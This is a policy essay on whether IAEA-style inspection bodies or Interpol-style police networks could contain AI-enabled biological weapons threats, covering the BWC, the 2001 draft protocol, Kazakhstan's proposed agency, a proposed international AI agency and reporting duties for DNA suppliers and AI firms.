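# Could an international body like Interpol or the IAEA contain AI-enabled biological threats?

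## What such a body would have to do, and what exists today

Biological weapons use organisms such as bacteria and viruses, or the poisons that organisms make (toxins), to harm people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty in force since 1975, bans them, but it has no inspectors to check whether its members comply. Other cross-border dangers have permanent organisations, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that declared nuclear material does not go into bombs, and Interpol, which connects the police forces of nearly every country. The lack of a similar organisation for biological weapons has become more pressing because artificial intelligence may make them easier to build. Could an international body modelled on the IAEA or Interpol contain the threat?

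The answer depends on what "contain" means, because the word covers three tasks. The first is to stop an actor from getting a weapon by keeping materials, equipment or know-how out of reach. The second is to detect the attempt, ideally before anyone uses the weapon and otherwise early enough in an outbreak for doctors to limit it. The third is to identify and punish whoever is responsible, which also helps with the first task to the extent that fear of exposure deters others.

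Succeeding at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. In 2018 nobody stopped jihadist plotters in Cologne from producing the toxin ricin, but German authorities detected the plot in time and foiled it (Patrick and Barton, 2024, *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*). In 1979 anthrax from an illicit Soviet weapons plant killed about seventy people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat for years, no outside body could investigate on site, and a Russian president admitted the military origin only after the Soviet Union had ended. The two cases also differ in who held the weapon. A government hunting a plotter needs information and help from its neighbours, but when the government itself runs the weapons programme, a body that relies on its cooperation will learn little.

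### How AI enters

Two kinds of AI system matter here. The first is general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which companies train on very large amounts of text, including scientific literature. A user can ask one to explain a paper, plan a piece of work or suggest why an experiment failed. This troubleshooting is the main concern, because published papers leave out much of what trained biologists learn in the lab, and a chatbot that answers every follow-up question might supply some of it to an untrained person. How much chatbots add to what the internet already offers (the "uplift") is disputed.

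Biological AI tools learn from genetic or protein sequences to predict how biological molecules behave or to design new ones. An early example is ESM3, which the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024. Patrick and Barton report that its developers trained it on more than 2.7 billion proteins and that it generates new ones on request, much as a chatbot generates sentences. Such tools are meant for finding medicines and useful materials, but a skilled user might also use them to design something harmful that does not occur in nature. Roughly, chatbots might enable more people to attempt a weapon, while design tools might enable experts to make weapons they otherwise could not. The distinction is blurry because a chatbot can operate other software for its user. Patrick and Barton point out that anyone making a weapon with either kind of tool still needs genetic material, laboratory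 skill, high-end equipment, money and a means of delivery, though they expect these hurdles to fall, partly because of AI.

### The inspection model: the IAEA

The IAEA's founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, requires it to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not serve any military purpose. The second duty led to "safeguards", the checks the agency uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

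The IAEA may apply safeguards only with consent, when the parties to an agreement or a single state ask for them, so its inspectors have no general right to enter a country that has not signed a safeguards agreement. A separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, made the system nearly universal by obliging every member without nuclear weapons to conclude such an agreement. By 30 June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. In 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

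*Verifying the BWC* (Revill, 2023), a primer for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the IAEA's checks work. A state declares its nuclear facilities and its stock of material, then reports transfers and changes. Inspectors visit, either routinely or at short notice, and leave seals, sensors and recorders in place. The method depends on material accounting, which means measuring what enters, leaves and remains in a plant so that any missing material shows up as a gap. The IAEA's Statute grants inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" needed for this accounting, and to the people who handle the material. After hidden programmes were discovered in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s, the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it give inspectors more ways to look for undeclared sites.

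When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board calls on the offending state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can suspend the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials. A persistent violator may also lose its membership privileges. The agency has no powers beyond these, and only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country or authorize the use of force.

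Iran's recent history shows the whole process at work. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement (UK government, 2025). Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites that same month, and the agency lost access to key facilities. The Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. It was the first such referral of Iran in twenty years, according to *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026). By then nobody outside Iran could say with confidence what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to bomb grade. Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto sanctions. So even under the strongest existing model, inspectors can verify only what they have access to,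 and punishment is left to the Security Council.

### The police model: Interpol

Interpol, based in Lyon, has 196 member countries. It does not carry out inspections, and its officials cannot arrest anyone. Each member runs a National Central Bureau, an office staffed by its own police. The bureaus exchange information with one another and with the secretariat. Members share databases of wanted people, fingerprints, DNA profiles and stolen passports, and they circulate colour-coded notices. A red notice asks police everywhere to find someone wanted by a court for trial or sentence and hold them pending extradition. An orange notice warns of an imminent danger to the public from a person, object, event or process, and a purple notice describes a criminal method or device.

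Countries don't have to act on any of these notices, and each decides under its own law whether a red notice justifies an arrest. Interpol's databases hold only what national police choose to enter. National authorities still carry out investigations, trials and punishment. Interpol's constitution also forbids it to take up political, military, religious or racial matters. The arrangement therefore suits a case like the Cologne plot, where governments share an interest in catching someone. It is much less useful when the suspect is a government, because the police who would have to supply the information work for that government.

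### The treaty without inspectors

The BWC has only fifteen articles. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists 189 states parties. Article I, as quoted in the overview, commits members never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in kinds or amounts "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

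Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans agents and toxins according to their purpose and does not list forbidden organisms. The same anthrax culture may be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons plant. The treaty therefore needs no amendment to cover agents that nobody had imagined in 1975, including any that an AI tool might design. However, an inspector could not settle a case by identifying the organism alone. Article I is harder to apply to software, because an AI model is neither an agent nor a toxin and the article does not mention designs or knowledge. Article III is more applicable, since it forbids members to assist anyone "in any way" to acquire biological weapons.

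Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory, so the treaty leaves private offenders to domestic law. Under Article X, members promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. A new body that restricted trade in laboratory equipment would have to make its rules compatible with that promise.

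A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request consultations under Article V or ask the Security Council to investigate under Article VI. Members have held two formal consultative meetings, in 1997 at Cuba's request and in 2022 at Russia's. All members have undertaken to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens, but any of the five permanent members can block one. Only Russia has lodged a complaint under Article VI, in 2022, over discredited claims about American-backed weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council did not adopt Russia's draft resolution.

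The members reassure one another through annual declarations, called confidence-building measures, which cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants, relevant laws and past weapons work. They agreed in 1986 to exchange these declarations, but the commitment is political and has no legal force, and Patrick and Barton describe the exchange as voluntary. Only a little over half of the members take part, and no inspectorate checks their answers. The treaty's Implementation Support Unit, which had four staff in 2023, services meetings and handles the declarations but has no power to monitor what members do. Patrick and Barton call the BWC "essentially a gentleman's agreement". That is a fair description of what holds a government to its own promise, but it understates the effect of Article IV, which has led many countries to pass criminal laws.

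### Investigating alleged use

The Secretary-General's Mechanism, a procedure outside the treaty that dates from a 1987 General Assembly resolution, fills part of the gap. According to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, any UN member state may report to the Secretary-General a possible use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons in violation of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans their use in war, or of customary international law. The Secretary-General may then open an investigation, send a team to the site and report the findings to all member states. No state can veto the investigation, because the Secretary-General alone decides whether to open it (Peace Research Institute Frankfurt [PRIF], 2026).

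The Mechanism has no standing team of investigators. Governments nominate people and laboratories to a roster, and the UN calls on them when a case arises. In July 2026 the roster held 649 qualified experts who could join a field team, 139 consultants who would advise on how to run the investigation, and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). The UN trains some of the experts in advance. At a course in Johannesburg that month, sixteen experts from eleven countries practised planning a mission, taking samples and interviewing witnesses, and an Interpol representative briefed them by video on managing a biological crime scene.

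The Mechanism's main restriction is that it covers only alleged use, so it does not apply to a state or group that is developing a weapon but has not yet used it, however strong the suspicion. A General Assembly resolution also cannot force a government to admit a team. Secretaries-General have activated the Mechanism three times, for Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and for Syria in 2013, always over chemical rather than biological weapons. A biological team would have to determine whether the outbreak was natural, which could take much longer than establishing the presence of a nerve agent.

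### The existing bodies and the three tasks

Two more organisations have a partial role. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its remit covers toxins, which are chemicals made by living things, but not bacteria or viruses. Any member may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, though Revill notes that none has ever done so. The World Health Organization (WHO) receives reports of dangerous outbreaks from governments and helps coordinate the response. Patrick and Barton say its strength is in handling natural outbreaks rather than investigating weapons.

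| Body | Stop | Detect in time | Identify and punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC support unit | Helps members carry out the treaty at home | Handles declarations but cannot check them | No role |
| Secretary-General's Mechanism | Deterrence at most | Acts only after alleged use | Establishes facts; cannot punish |
| OPCW (toxins only) | Checks declared chemical sites | Challenge inspections, so far unused | Investigates alleged use; penalties rest with states and the UN |
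| WHO | Advice on laboratory safety and security | Outbreak reports, which show disease and not intent | No mandate to assign blame |
| Interpol | Warnings and police training | Passes on what national police supply | Helps trace suspects; arrest and trial are national |

The largest gap is that no international body has standing authority to investigate a suspected programme to develop a living agent as a weapon before anyone uses it.

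People who accept this description draw three different conclusions from it. Some want an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA, such as the International Agency for Biological Safety that Kazakhstan's president proposed in 2020. Others want to extend the Interpol model into a police and warning network aimed mainly at individuals and small groups. A third group would create no new agency and would focus instead on shared standards for laboratories, DNA suppliers and AI developers, on national enforcement, and on defences that work whatever the cause of an outbreak.

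## The case for an inspection agency like the IAEA

Supporters of an inspection agency start with the incentives of a government that is considering cheating. In *Protection Pending*, Enemark (2000) argued that a state that broke the Biological Weapons Convention would probably escape detection easily, and that tighter controls on other weapons were making the problem worse. The treaty banning chemical weapons had come into force in 1997 with provisions for inspections, and nuclear controls were tightening, so a government that still wanted a weapon of mass destruction would turn to biological weapons, which nobody inspected.

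The lack of inspectors also harms governments that keep the rules, because they have no way to prove that they do. Enemark cites a 1993 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment that named twelve governments suspected of secret biological weapons programmes, including American partners such as Israel and South Korea. The report may have been wrong about some of them, but a government on the list could do little except deny the charge. Kazakhstan's *Concept note on the creation of an International Agency for Biological Safety* (2021) similarly complains that relations between states soured over accusations that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory or a weapons programme. It calls for a competent international body to deal with such claims.

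A permanent staff would also build skill. The Secretary-General's Mechanism relies on a roster of outside experts and has yet to handle a biological case. Kazakhstan's (2022) summary of an April 2022 conference records a proposal for a rapid response team of permanently employed and trained experts, supported by a network of designated laboratories and a scientific board of 15 to 20 specialists. Inspectors who spent their careers in vaccine plants would know what an ordinary one looks like, and few people on a roster do.

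The argument about cheating is plausible, but it does not fully fit the record. Enemark also reports an American estimate that around 100 countries had the technical capacity for a biological weapons programme, while relatively few had one. Most governments that could have cheated with little fear of inspectors did not, probably in large part because they were morally repelled by the weapons and doubted their military value. An inspectorate would therefore have to prove effective against a few determined governments, which are also the most likely to hide their work well.

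### The chemical weapons precedent

The OPCW, the inspectorate of the chemical weapons treaty, is the nearest working example. It is a closer match than the IAEA because it deals with a large civilian industry whose ordinary products and equipment can also be used in a weapons programme.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules, based on their toxicity and whether they have been used in weapons. Each member must declare its relevant facilities. Under the US rule *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, a plant must submit a declaration if it makes more than a set quantity of a chemical on any schedule. For Schedule 2, the duty extends to plants that only process or consume the chemicals. These obligations bind private companies and individuals as well as state facilities, so the treaty has brought international declarations and inspections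 to commercial chemical plants. This suggests that private industry can operate under such a system.

The OPCW precedent is weaker for investigating suspected violations, because its challenge inspections have never been used. Supporters can argue that the threat of inspection is enough to deter cheating, but the lack of use is also consistent with the sceptics' view that nobody dares to use the power and it therefore has no deterrent effect. The OPCW has at least shown that a standing organisation can take on work its founders did not plan in detail. Participants at the 2022 conference cited its fact-finding missions and its adaptation to chemical terrorism.

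Kazakhstan itself concedes that nobody can simply copy the chemical system, because the BWC judges a pathogen by its purpose.

### The organisation drafted in 2001

Governments have already designed a biological equivalent of the OPCW. A negotiating group of BWC members met in 24 regular sessions between January 1995 and August 2001, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. In March 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, put forward a complete draft protocol of 210 pages. The talks collapsed that year when the United States rejected the draft. Its ambassador said that the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The draft is still the fullest account of what an inspection agency for biology would do.

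The protocol would have been a separate treaty, open to every BWC member. It would have taken effect once 65 members had ratified it, including a minimum number from each region. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* reports that it would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons with about 250 staff. A conference of all members would have met yearly to set policy and act on violations. An executive council of 51 elected states would have approved investigations and considered concerns about compliance. A technical secretariat under a director-general would have collected declarations and sent out the inspectors.

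Inspectors would use states' declarations to decide where to look. On joining the protocol, a state would disclose any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and its entry into the BWC, along with its defensive work of the previous ten years. Every April it would then declare its current biodefence programmes, its maximum-containment laboratories and several other kinds of site. It would have to declare a high-containment laboratory if the laboratory was larger than 100 square metres and had, for example, made vaccines or genetically modified any agent on the protocol's list. Pearson, Dando and Sims, who supported the protocol, approved of these thresholds in *The Composite Protocol Text* (2001) because they left out facilities of very little relevance.

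Inspectors would make visits to check the declarations. Brugger gives a maximum of 120 visits a year, with half to three-quarters going to declared facilities picked at random. Every state with declared facilities would receive at least two random visits in five years and no more than seven in any one year. The host would get fourteen days' notice, and the team would have at most four people. These visits were meant to encourage accurate declarations and, with that much notice, were unlikely to surprise anyone.

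A different procedure applied when a declaration looked wrong or a state seemed to have left out a facility. If letters and a meeting failed to settle the doubt, the director-general could suggest that the state offer a visit. If the state did not offer one within 21 days, the council could vote to impose a visit with seven days' notice.

For real suspicion there were investigations, which any member could request against another. The director-general would first check that the request contained the required information, such as the approximate time and place of the alleged activity. The voting rules then depended on what the accuser alleged and where:

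| Allegation | Place | Council vote |
|---|---|---|
| A facility is breaking the ban | Any member state | Goes ahead only if a majority votes for it |
| Someone has used a biological weapon | The requesting state | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
| Someone has used a biological weapon | Another state | Goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it |
| An outbreak of disease looks suspicious | The requesting state | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it |
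| An outbreak of disease looks suspicious | Another state | Goes ahead only if a majority votes for it |

The rules made it easier for a state to call investigators to its own territory than to send them into a laboratory in another state. The second kind of inquiry, a facility investigation, required 26 of the council's 51 votes, but it would have closed the largest gap in today's arrangements. Once the council agreed, up to 25 investigators could arrive with as little as twelve hours' notice. The state had to let them into the facility within 108 hours of being notified, and they could stay for 84 hours.

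If the organisation found a breach, its conference could suspend the offender's rights and recommend collective measures to the other members. The council could take grave and urgent cases straight to the UN General Assembly or Security Council. The draft's enforcement powers went no further than those in the IAEA's Statute.

### Kazakhstan's agency

The idea of a biological inspectorate returned during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 23 September 2020 Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety (IABS) to the UN General Assembly. The agency would be based on the BWC and accountable to the Security Council. It was the last of five proposals in a speech largely about the pandemic. The Trench's *Biological weapons* (2025), a commentary on an arms control blog, notes that the speech left unclear whether the agency would be part of the BWC or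 another specialised UN agency alongside the World Health Organization.

The 2021 concept note proposed an agency with inspection powers modelled on the IAEA's. The agency would also oversee modern biological technologies, keep a UN register of discoveries with military uses, set up a multilateral export control mechanism and help organise international vaccine projects. The note proposed a "small compact staff" for all this work, with some members working remotely from different countries. Participants at the 2022 conference recognised that the staff would be too small for so many tasks, and advised Kazakhstan to begin with fewer functions.

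By November 2024 the proposal looked much more like a conventional treaty body. Kazakhstan's *Possible elements of a Draft Statute of an International Agency* (2024) has the same three organs as the 2001 protocol: a conference of members, an executive council (the draft leaves its size blank) and a technical secretariat. Like the protocol, it would enter into force after 65 ratifications. It no longer includes the vaccine projects or the register of discoveries. The agency would take over the BWC's annual declarations, along with the UN staff and money that support them, and host a fund for technical assistance and a panel of science advisers.

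The name also changed, to International Agency for Biological Security. Safety usually means preventing accidental exposure or release, while security means preventing theft, misuse and deliberate harm. Kazakhstan's *Updated concept paper on an International Agency for Biological Security (IABS)* (2024) explains that states preferred "security" when they negotiated a General Assembly resolution that autumn. The Trench points out that Kazakh and Russian each use a single word for both ideas, which partly explains the original confusion. The new name still moved the project away from public health and closer to the treaty.

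The 2024 draft lacks inspection powers. Under Article II, the agency will verify compliance on the basis of a "Verification Annex", which nobody has written. Until the annex exists, the secretariat may only plan and prepare. The annex would be part of the BWC itself, and the BWC's members would have to adopt it. Under the current draft, 65 governments could therefore found the agency, but they could not give it inspectors with a right of entry until the wider membership agreed.

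Kazakhstan defends this order of events by citing nuclear history. The IAEA already existed when the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged most of the treaty's members to accept safeguards, so Kazakhstan argues that BWC members could agree on an agency now and negotiate its powers later. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also describes the IAEA's slow growth. Its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding in 1957. The comparison is partly fair, but it makes the IABS look stronger than it is, because the IAEA's Statute contained a right of access for states to accept and the IABS draft has none.

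### An agency for AI models

Neither biological body would examine an AI model. In 2023 several people proposed a separate agency that would. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) recounts that they included OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who called for something like the IAEA in a post on governing "superintelligence". Belfield adds the Pope and the UN Secretary-General to the list, but admits that nobody offered a substantive plan at the time.

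Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found recurring objections to the comparison: governments do not agree on the danger, private companies lead the field, the technology changes faster than institutions do, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because working out why a nuclear institution would fail for AI is informative.

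In his paper, Belfield tries to supply the missing plan. His International AI Agency would have three tasks modelled on the IAEA's: set safety and security standards for the most powerful AI systems, monitor whether companies and countries meet them, and spread access to the technology and its benefits. It would begin without a founding treaty. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test new models, would first compare methods and share results. Governments would then turn the common methods into standards at international AI summits. Monitoring would start with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and could later include remote checks on the chips in large data centres. On-site inspection would come last, and Belfield calls it a long-term goal.

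The incentive to join would be access to advanced AI chips. Under a companion "Secure Chips Agreement", which Belfield models on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that failed the agency's standards. The agency would monitor individual companies and data centres. A 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues, which Belfield discusses as the closest alternative, would instead have an international body certify whole jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does.

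Belfield expects the national institutes to test how far a model can help a malicious user cause harm with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and he suggests that one institute might specialise in tests of biological "upskilling" for the others. If governments agreed on what level of biological capability was too dangerous, national regulators could hold back a model that reached it until its developer added protections. The international agency would set the common standard and check that countries applied it, so that developers could not avoid the standard by moving to another country.

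The design covers chatbots much better than biological AI tools. Belfield decides which models deserve scrutiny by the computing power used to train them, and the threshold he describes is 10^26 operations. He chose this measure because only a handful of companies can afford such a training run, which keeps the burden on everyone else low. A biological AI tool trained with less would fall below the threshold, whatever it could design. Belfield expects the safety institutes to turn to biological design tools eventually, but his threshold does not require anyone to submit them. He also says the scheme becomes less compelling if better methods let developers build powerful models with much less computing power.

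Set side by side, the three designs have little overlap in what they cover:

| | Draft protocol (2001) | IABS (2024 draft) | International AI Agency (Belfield) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | New treaty for BWC members | New treaty for BWC members | None at first; grows out of AI safety institutes and summits |
| Organs | Conference, council of 51, secretariat of about 250 | Conference, council of unstated size, secretariat | Not specified |
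| Powers | Declarations, visits, investigations | Handles existing declarations; inspection awaits an annex | Standards and monitoring; data-centre inspections later |
| Answers to | Its member states | Its member states | Participating governments |
| Laboratories | Yes | Yes, once the annex exists | No |
| AI models | No | Only as a topic for science advisers | Yes, above a computing threshold |

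Kazakhstan's 2021 note and 2024 draft statute do not mention AI, and its updated concept paper names it once, in a list of scientific developments that the advisers might follow. The agency could warn members about a new AI model but would have no means of testing it or requesting anything from its developer.

A laboratory inspectorate might still catch an AI-enabled programme when the work moved from the computer to the bench. The list of dangerous agents in the 2001 protocol text was explicitly not exhaustive, so investigators could have pursued something that an AI tool had invented. But several of the triggers for routine declaration depended on that same list, which could name only known organisms and toxins. A programme built on new designs would be less likely to be declared and more likely to come to light, if at all, through an accusation. For an individual working alone, the protocol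 relied on national criminal law, as the BWC does now.

### Overlap, secrets and the veto

Several participants at the 2022 conference worried that the IABS would repeat work that other bodies already do. They singled out the vaccine projects, which looked like the WHO's work, and Kazakhstan dropped them. In its 2024 concept paper, Kazakhstan also replied that the WHO itself works on security, since it publishes guidance on laboratory biosecurity and can send out an inspection team. This shows that health and security work already overlap, but it also makes the objection harder to dismiss, because a government that wants help securing its laboratories may see little need for a second agency.

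Kazakhstan's proposal deals more convincingly with the Secretary-General's Mechanism. Under the draft statute, the IABS would support the Mechanism's investigations when the Secretary-General or the state concerned asked for help, and would not run a rival procedure. Permanent staff could keep skills and equipment ready between cases. The 2001 organisation would have overlapped more with the Mechanism, since it could investigate alleged use itself, but it could also have investigated facilities before any weapon was used, which the Mechanism cannot do. The case for a new agency therefore rests mainly on facility investigations. An enlarged BWC support unit could do most of the work left to the IABS until it has its annex.

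Commercial secrets are a harder problem, because every protection for a company also restricts inspectors. According to Belfield, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. The negotiators made large concessions to the industry. During a visit, only the host could operate the cameras, and visitors needed the host's agreement to use other equipment. Drug factories were exempt from random visits until at least the first review of the protocol. Even in a full investigation, a state could cover sensitive equipment, limit the time inspectors spent in a room, refuse samples and have the final say on access.

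A state that used these rights to the full could leave investigators with little to examine. The draft would have required a host that restricted access to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance in some other way. That would at least have put a refusal on the record for the council to weigh, though a refusal can look the same whether a company is protecting a drug formula or a government is hiding a weapon. The 2024 draft leaves the issue to a confidentiality annex, which is also unwritten. Belfield describes a technical option that biologists lack, in which an auditor could send a chip a cryptographic challenge to learn whether it was being used for an undeclared training run, without seeing what it was computing. Tests of a model's biological capability can't avoid exposing sensitive information in this way, because the testers need access to the model and their results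 may themselves be sensitive.

The most serious defect in Kazakhstan's original proposal was that it made the agency accountable to the Security Council. Others have accused some of the five governments with a veto there of having biological weapons programmes, and the Council could have prevented the agency from investigating them or their allies. At the 2022 conference, speakers objected that the BWC's own members should be in charge, and Singapore argued in 2024 that a technical agency needs independence to investigate possible violations. Kazakhstan gave way, and the IABS would now answer to its members, report annually to the General Assembly, and report to the Security Council "when appropriate".

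An agency that doesn't answer to the Security Council still needs a rule for who can block an inspection. The 2001 text gave each of the 51 members of its council one vote and no veto. The IABS draft lets its council write its own voting rules, subject to the conference's approval, and asks the conference to decide matters of substance by consensus where possible. If inspections required consensus, every member would have the veto that Kazakhstan took away from the Security Council's five permanent members. Belfield thinks the most likely AI agency is one made up of American allies, without China. Leaving out a rival would make decisions easier, but the agency would have no access to the models of one of the two leading AI powers.

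## The case for a police and warning network like Interpol

Inspection agencies watch governments, but people who favour a police network are thinking of a person or small group with no state behind them and no declared facility to inspect. Such a suspect may still leave traces, such as a worrying conversation with a chatbot, an odd order at a DNA supplier, a colleague's complaint or a parcel that customs officers opened. Each trace reaches someone different, often in a different country, and most of those people cannot arrest anyone. On this view, an international body should combine these warnings and pass them to a police force that can act. It would need no new treaty on inspections, because police already have search powers in their own countries.

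Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* calls the American record of intercepting biological material "defined more by luck than by design". Border agents can seize a suspicious sample but have no standard procedure for identifying it, and unlicensed laboratories have operated until someone found them by accident.

### What Interpol already does about biological crime

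Interpol has worked on bioterrorism for more than twenty years. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity, paid for Interpol's first dedicated unit with a grant of nearly one million dollars, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Interpol*. In early 2005 Interpol expected more than 400 delegates from at least 120 countries at a conference on the subject in Lyon, according to The Daily Star's *Interpol mobilises against bioterror* (2005).

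Interpol's Bioterrorism Prevention Unit now spends much of its effort on training. Under Interpol's *Global Biosecurity Enhancement Programme* (2023), which runs to 2027, the unit assesses how well a country can prevent and handle biological incidents, draws up a plan and offers up to four activities to fill the gaps. A project begun in 2018 taught police to investigate illicit online trade in chemical and biological materials. In Global Partnership's *INTERPOL Bioterrorism Prevention Unit's activities to support the global law enforcement community*, the unit says that countries it trained later reported several arrests. It does not describe the cases, so the arrests are weak evidence that the training stopped anything serious.

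The nearest thing to a warning network is Interpol's BioTracker tool. *BioTracker* (2022) describes an online form through which police report biological threats and incidents, and a shared database of their reports. The database can include personal data on people involved in deliberate threats or in smuggling biological materials and equipment. Interpol adds information from outside sources, looks for unusual outbreaks and alerts its members. It can also issue notices about biological incidents at a member's request or on its own initiative, according to its *Police Data Management and Analysis (Bioterrorism)*. But the tool serves law enforcement, so a DNA supplier that receives a worrying order has to report it to its national police, who may not pass the warning on.

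Two agreements in late 2026 extended Interpol's reach. In October it signed a cooperation agreement with the World Health Organization that covers unusual biological events, "whether naturally occurring, accidental or deliberate" (WAM's *INTERPOL, WHO sign agreement to strengthen global health* (2026)). That could help when doctors see a strange outbreak before police know of any crime. In December its General Assembly voted 106 to 1 for a resolution on the use of AI in crime and terrorism. The Standard's *Interpol warns AI fuels scams and terror as members back misuse resolution* (2026) reports that the resolution calls for better information sharing and encourages members to work with AI developers. Interpol's cybercrime director said much of the intelligence behind police action against online crime already comes from companies. However, the officials who presented the resolution talked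 about scams, hacking and propaganda, and the resolution's encouragement does not oblige developers to report anything.

### A duty on every state: Resolution 1540

Police cooperation works best when the same act is a crime in both countries, since extradition usually depends on it. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, provides much of this shared legal basis. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every UN member, including the few that have not joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

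The resolution imposes three main duties on states. They must not support "non-state actors" (people or organisations acting without a state's lawful authority) that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using these weapons, and from attempting, assisting or financing any of these acts. They must also secure and account for related materials, police their borders and control exports. For biological weapons, these duties spell out much of what Article IV of the BWC already required of its members.

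Supporters of a police network can point out that the resolution took one vote, while negotiators spent more than six years on the 2001 inspection protocol, which never took effect. The drawback of moving so quickly was that fifteen governments legislated for all the others, and some countries still lack the laws or staff to comply. A Security Council committee reviews what states report and helps match requests for assistance with offers, but it cannot inspect or punish a country. The resolution also calls on states to work with industry and inform companies of their obligations, but it does not require companies to report suspicious customers.

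### What company reports would need

In most countries, banks must already report payments they suspect involve crime to a financial intelligence unit, a national office that compares these reports and passes the promising ones to police. The bank doesn't have to prove a crime and isn't allowed to warn the customer. The law generally protects it from lawsuits over reports it makes in good faith. More than 170 of these units exchange information across borders as members of the Egmont Group. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and publicly lists countries with serious failings.

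Only parts of a similar system exist for biology. A complete one would need a reporting duty, a common format, a legal basis for sharing customer data, and a national contact point.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy under which federally funded life scientists may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) explains that these suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Screening services will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers.

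AI companies have less specific duties. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, including harm that results from a catastrophic risk. A customer merely asking alarming questions does not count as one, so companies largely decide for themselves which users to report, and to whom. Some publish what they find. Anthropic, for example, disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while seeking help with pathogens or toxins (War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*). But publishing such cases does not by itself give police the users' names.

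A common format would let an analyst recognise that two reports concern the same person or design. NIST, the American standards institute, will standardise the procedures for reporting DNA orders. For biological AI tools, Berke, Kilian and colleagues propose a tamper-evident record of how a user produced a design, which DNA suppliers and regulators could check (*Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, 2026). They judge the technology mature. The main obstacles they see are that nobody is in place to run the shared system, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and few institutions could review the records and act on them. They advise governments to settle who would run the system before investing further in the technology.

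The legal basis is the least developed part. The main American statute on stored messages, so far as it applies to chatbots, lets a provider voluntarily disclose their contents when it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. But the argument for pooling is that weak signals matter, and a weak signal such as one odd question is hardly an emergency. Bank secrecy once raised a similar problem, and legislators dealt with it by passing laws that required reporting and protected those who reported.

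Interpol's existing National Central Bureaus could serve as the contact points, and delegates at the December assembly revised the quality standards for these offices (*INTERPOL assembly closes in HK* (2026)). But few of the police officers who staff them could tell an alarming DNA order from a routine one. A better arrangement would probably follow the model used in banking. A national unit with some biologists on its staff would receive the reports, discard most of them, and send the rest to the bureau when a case crossed a border.

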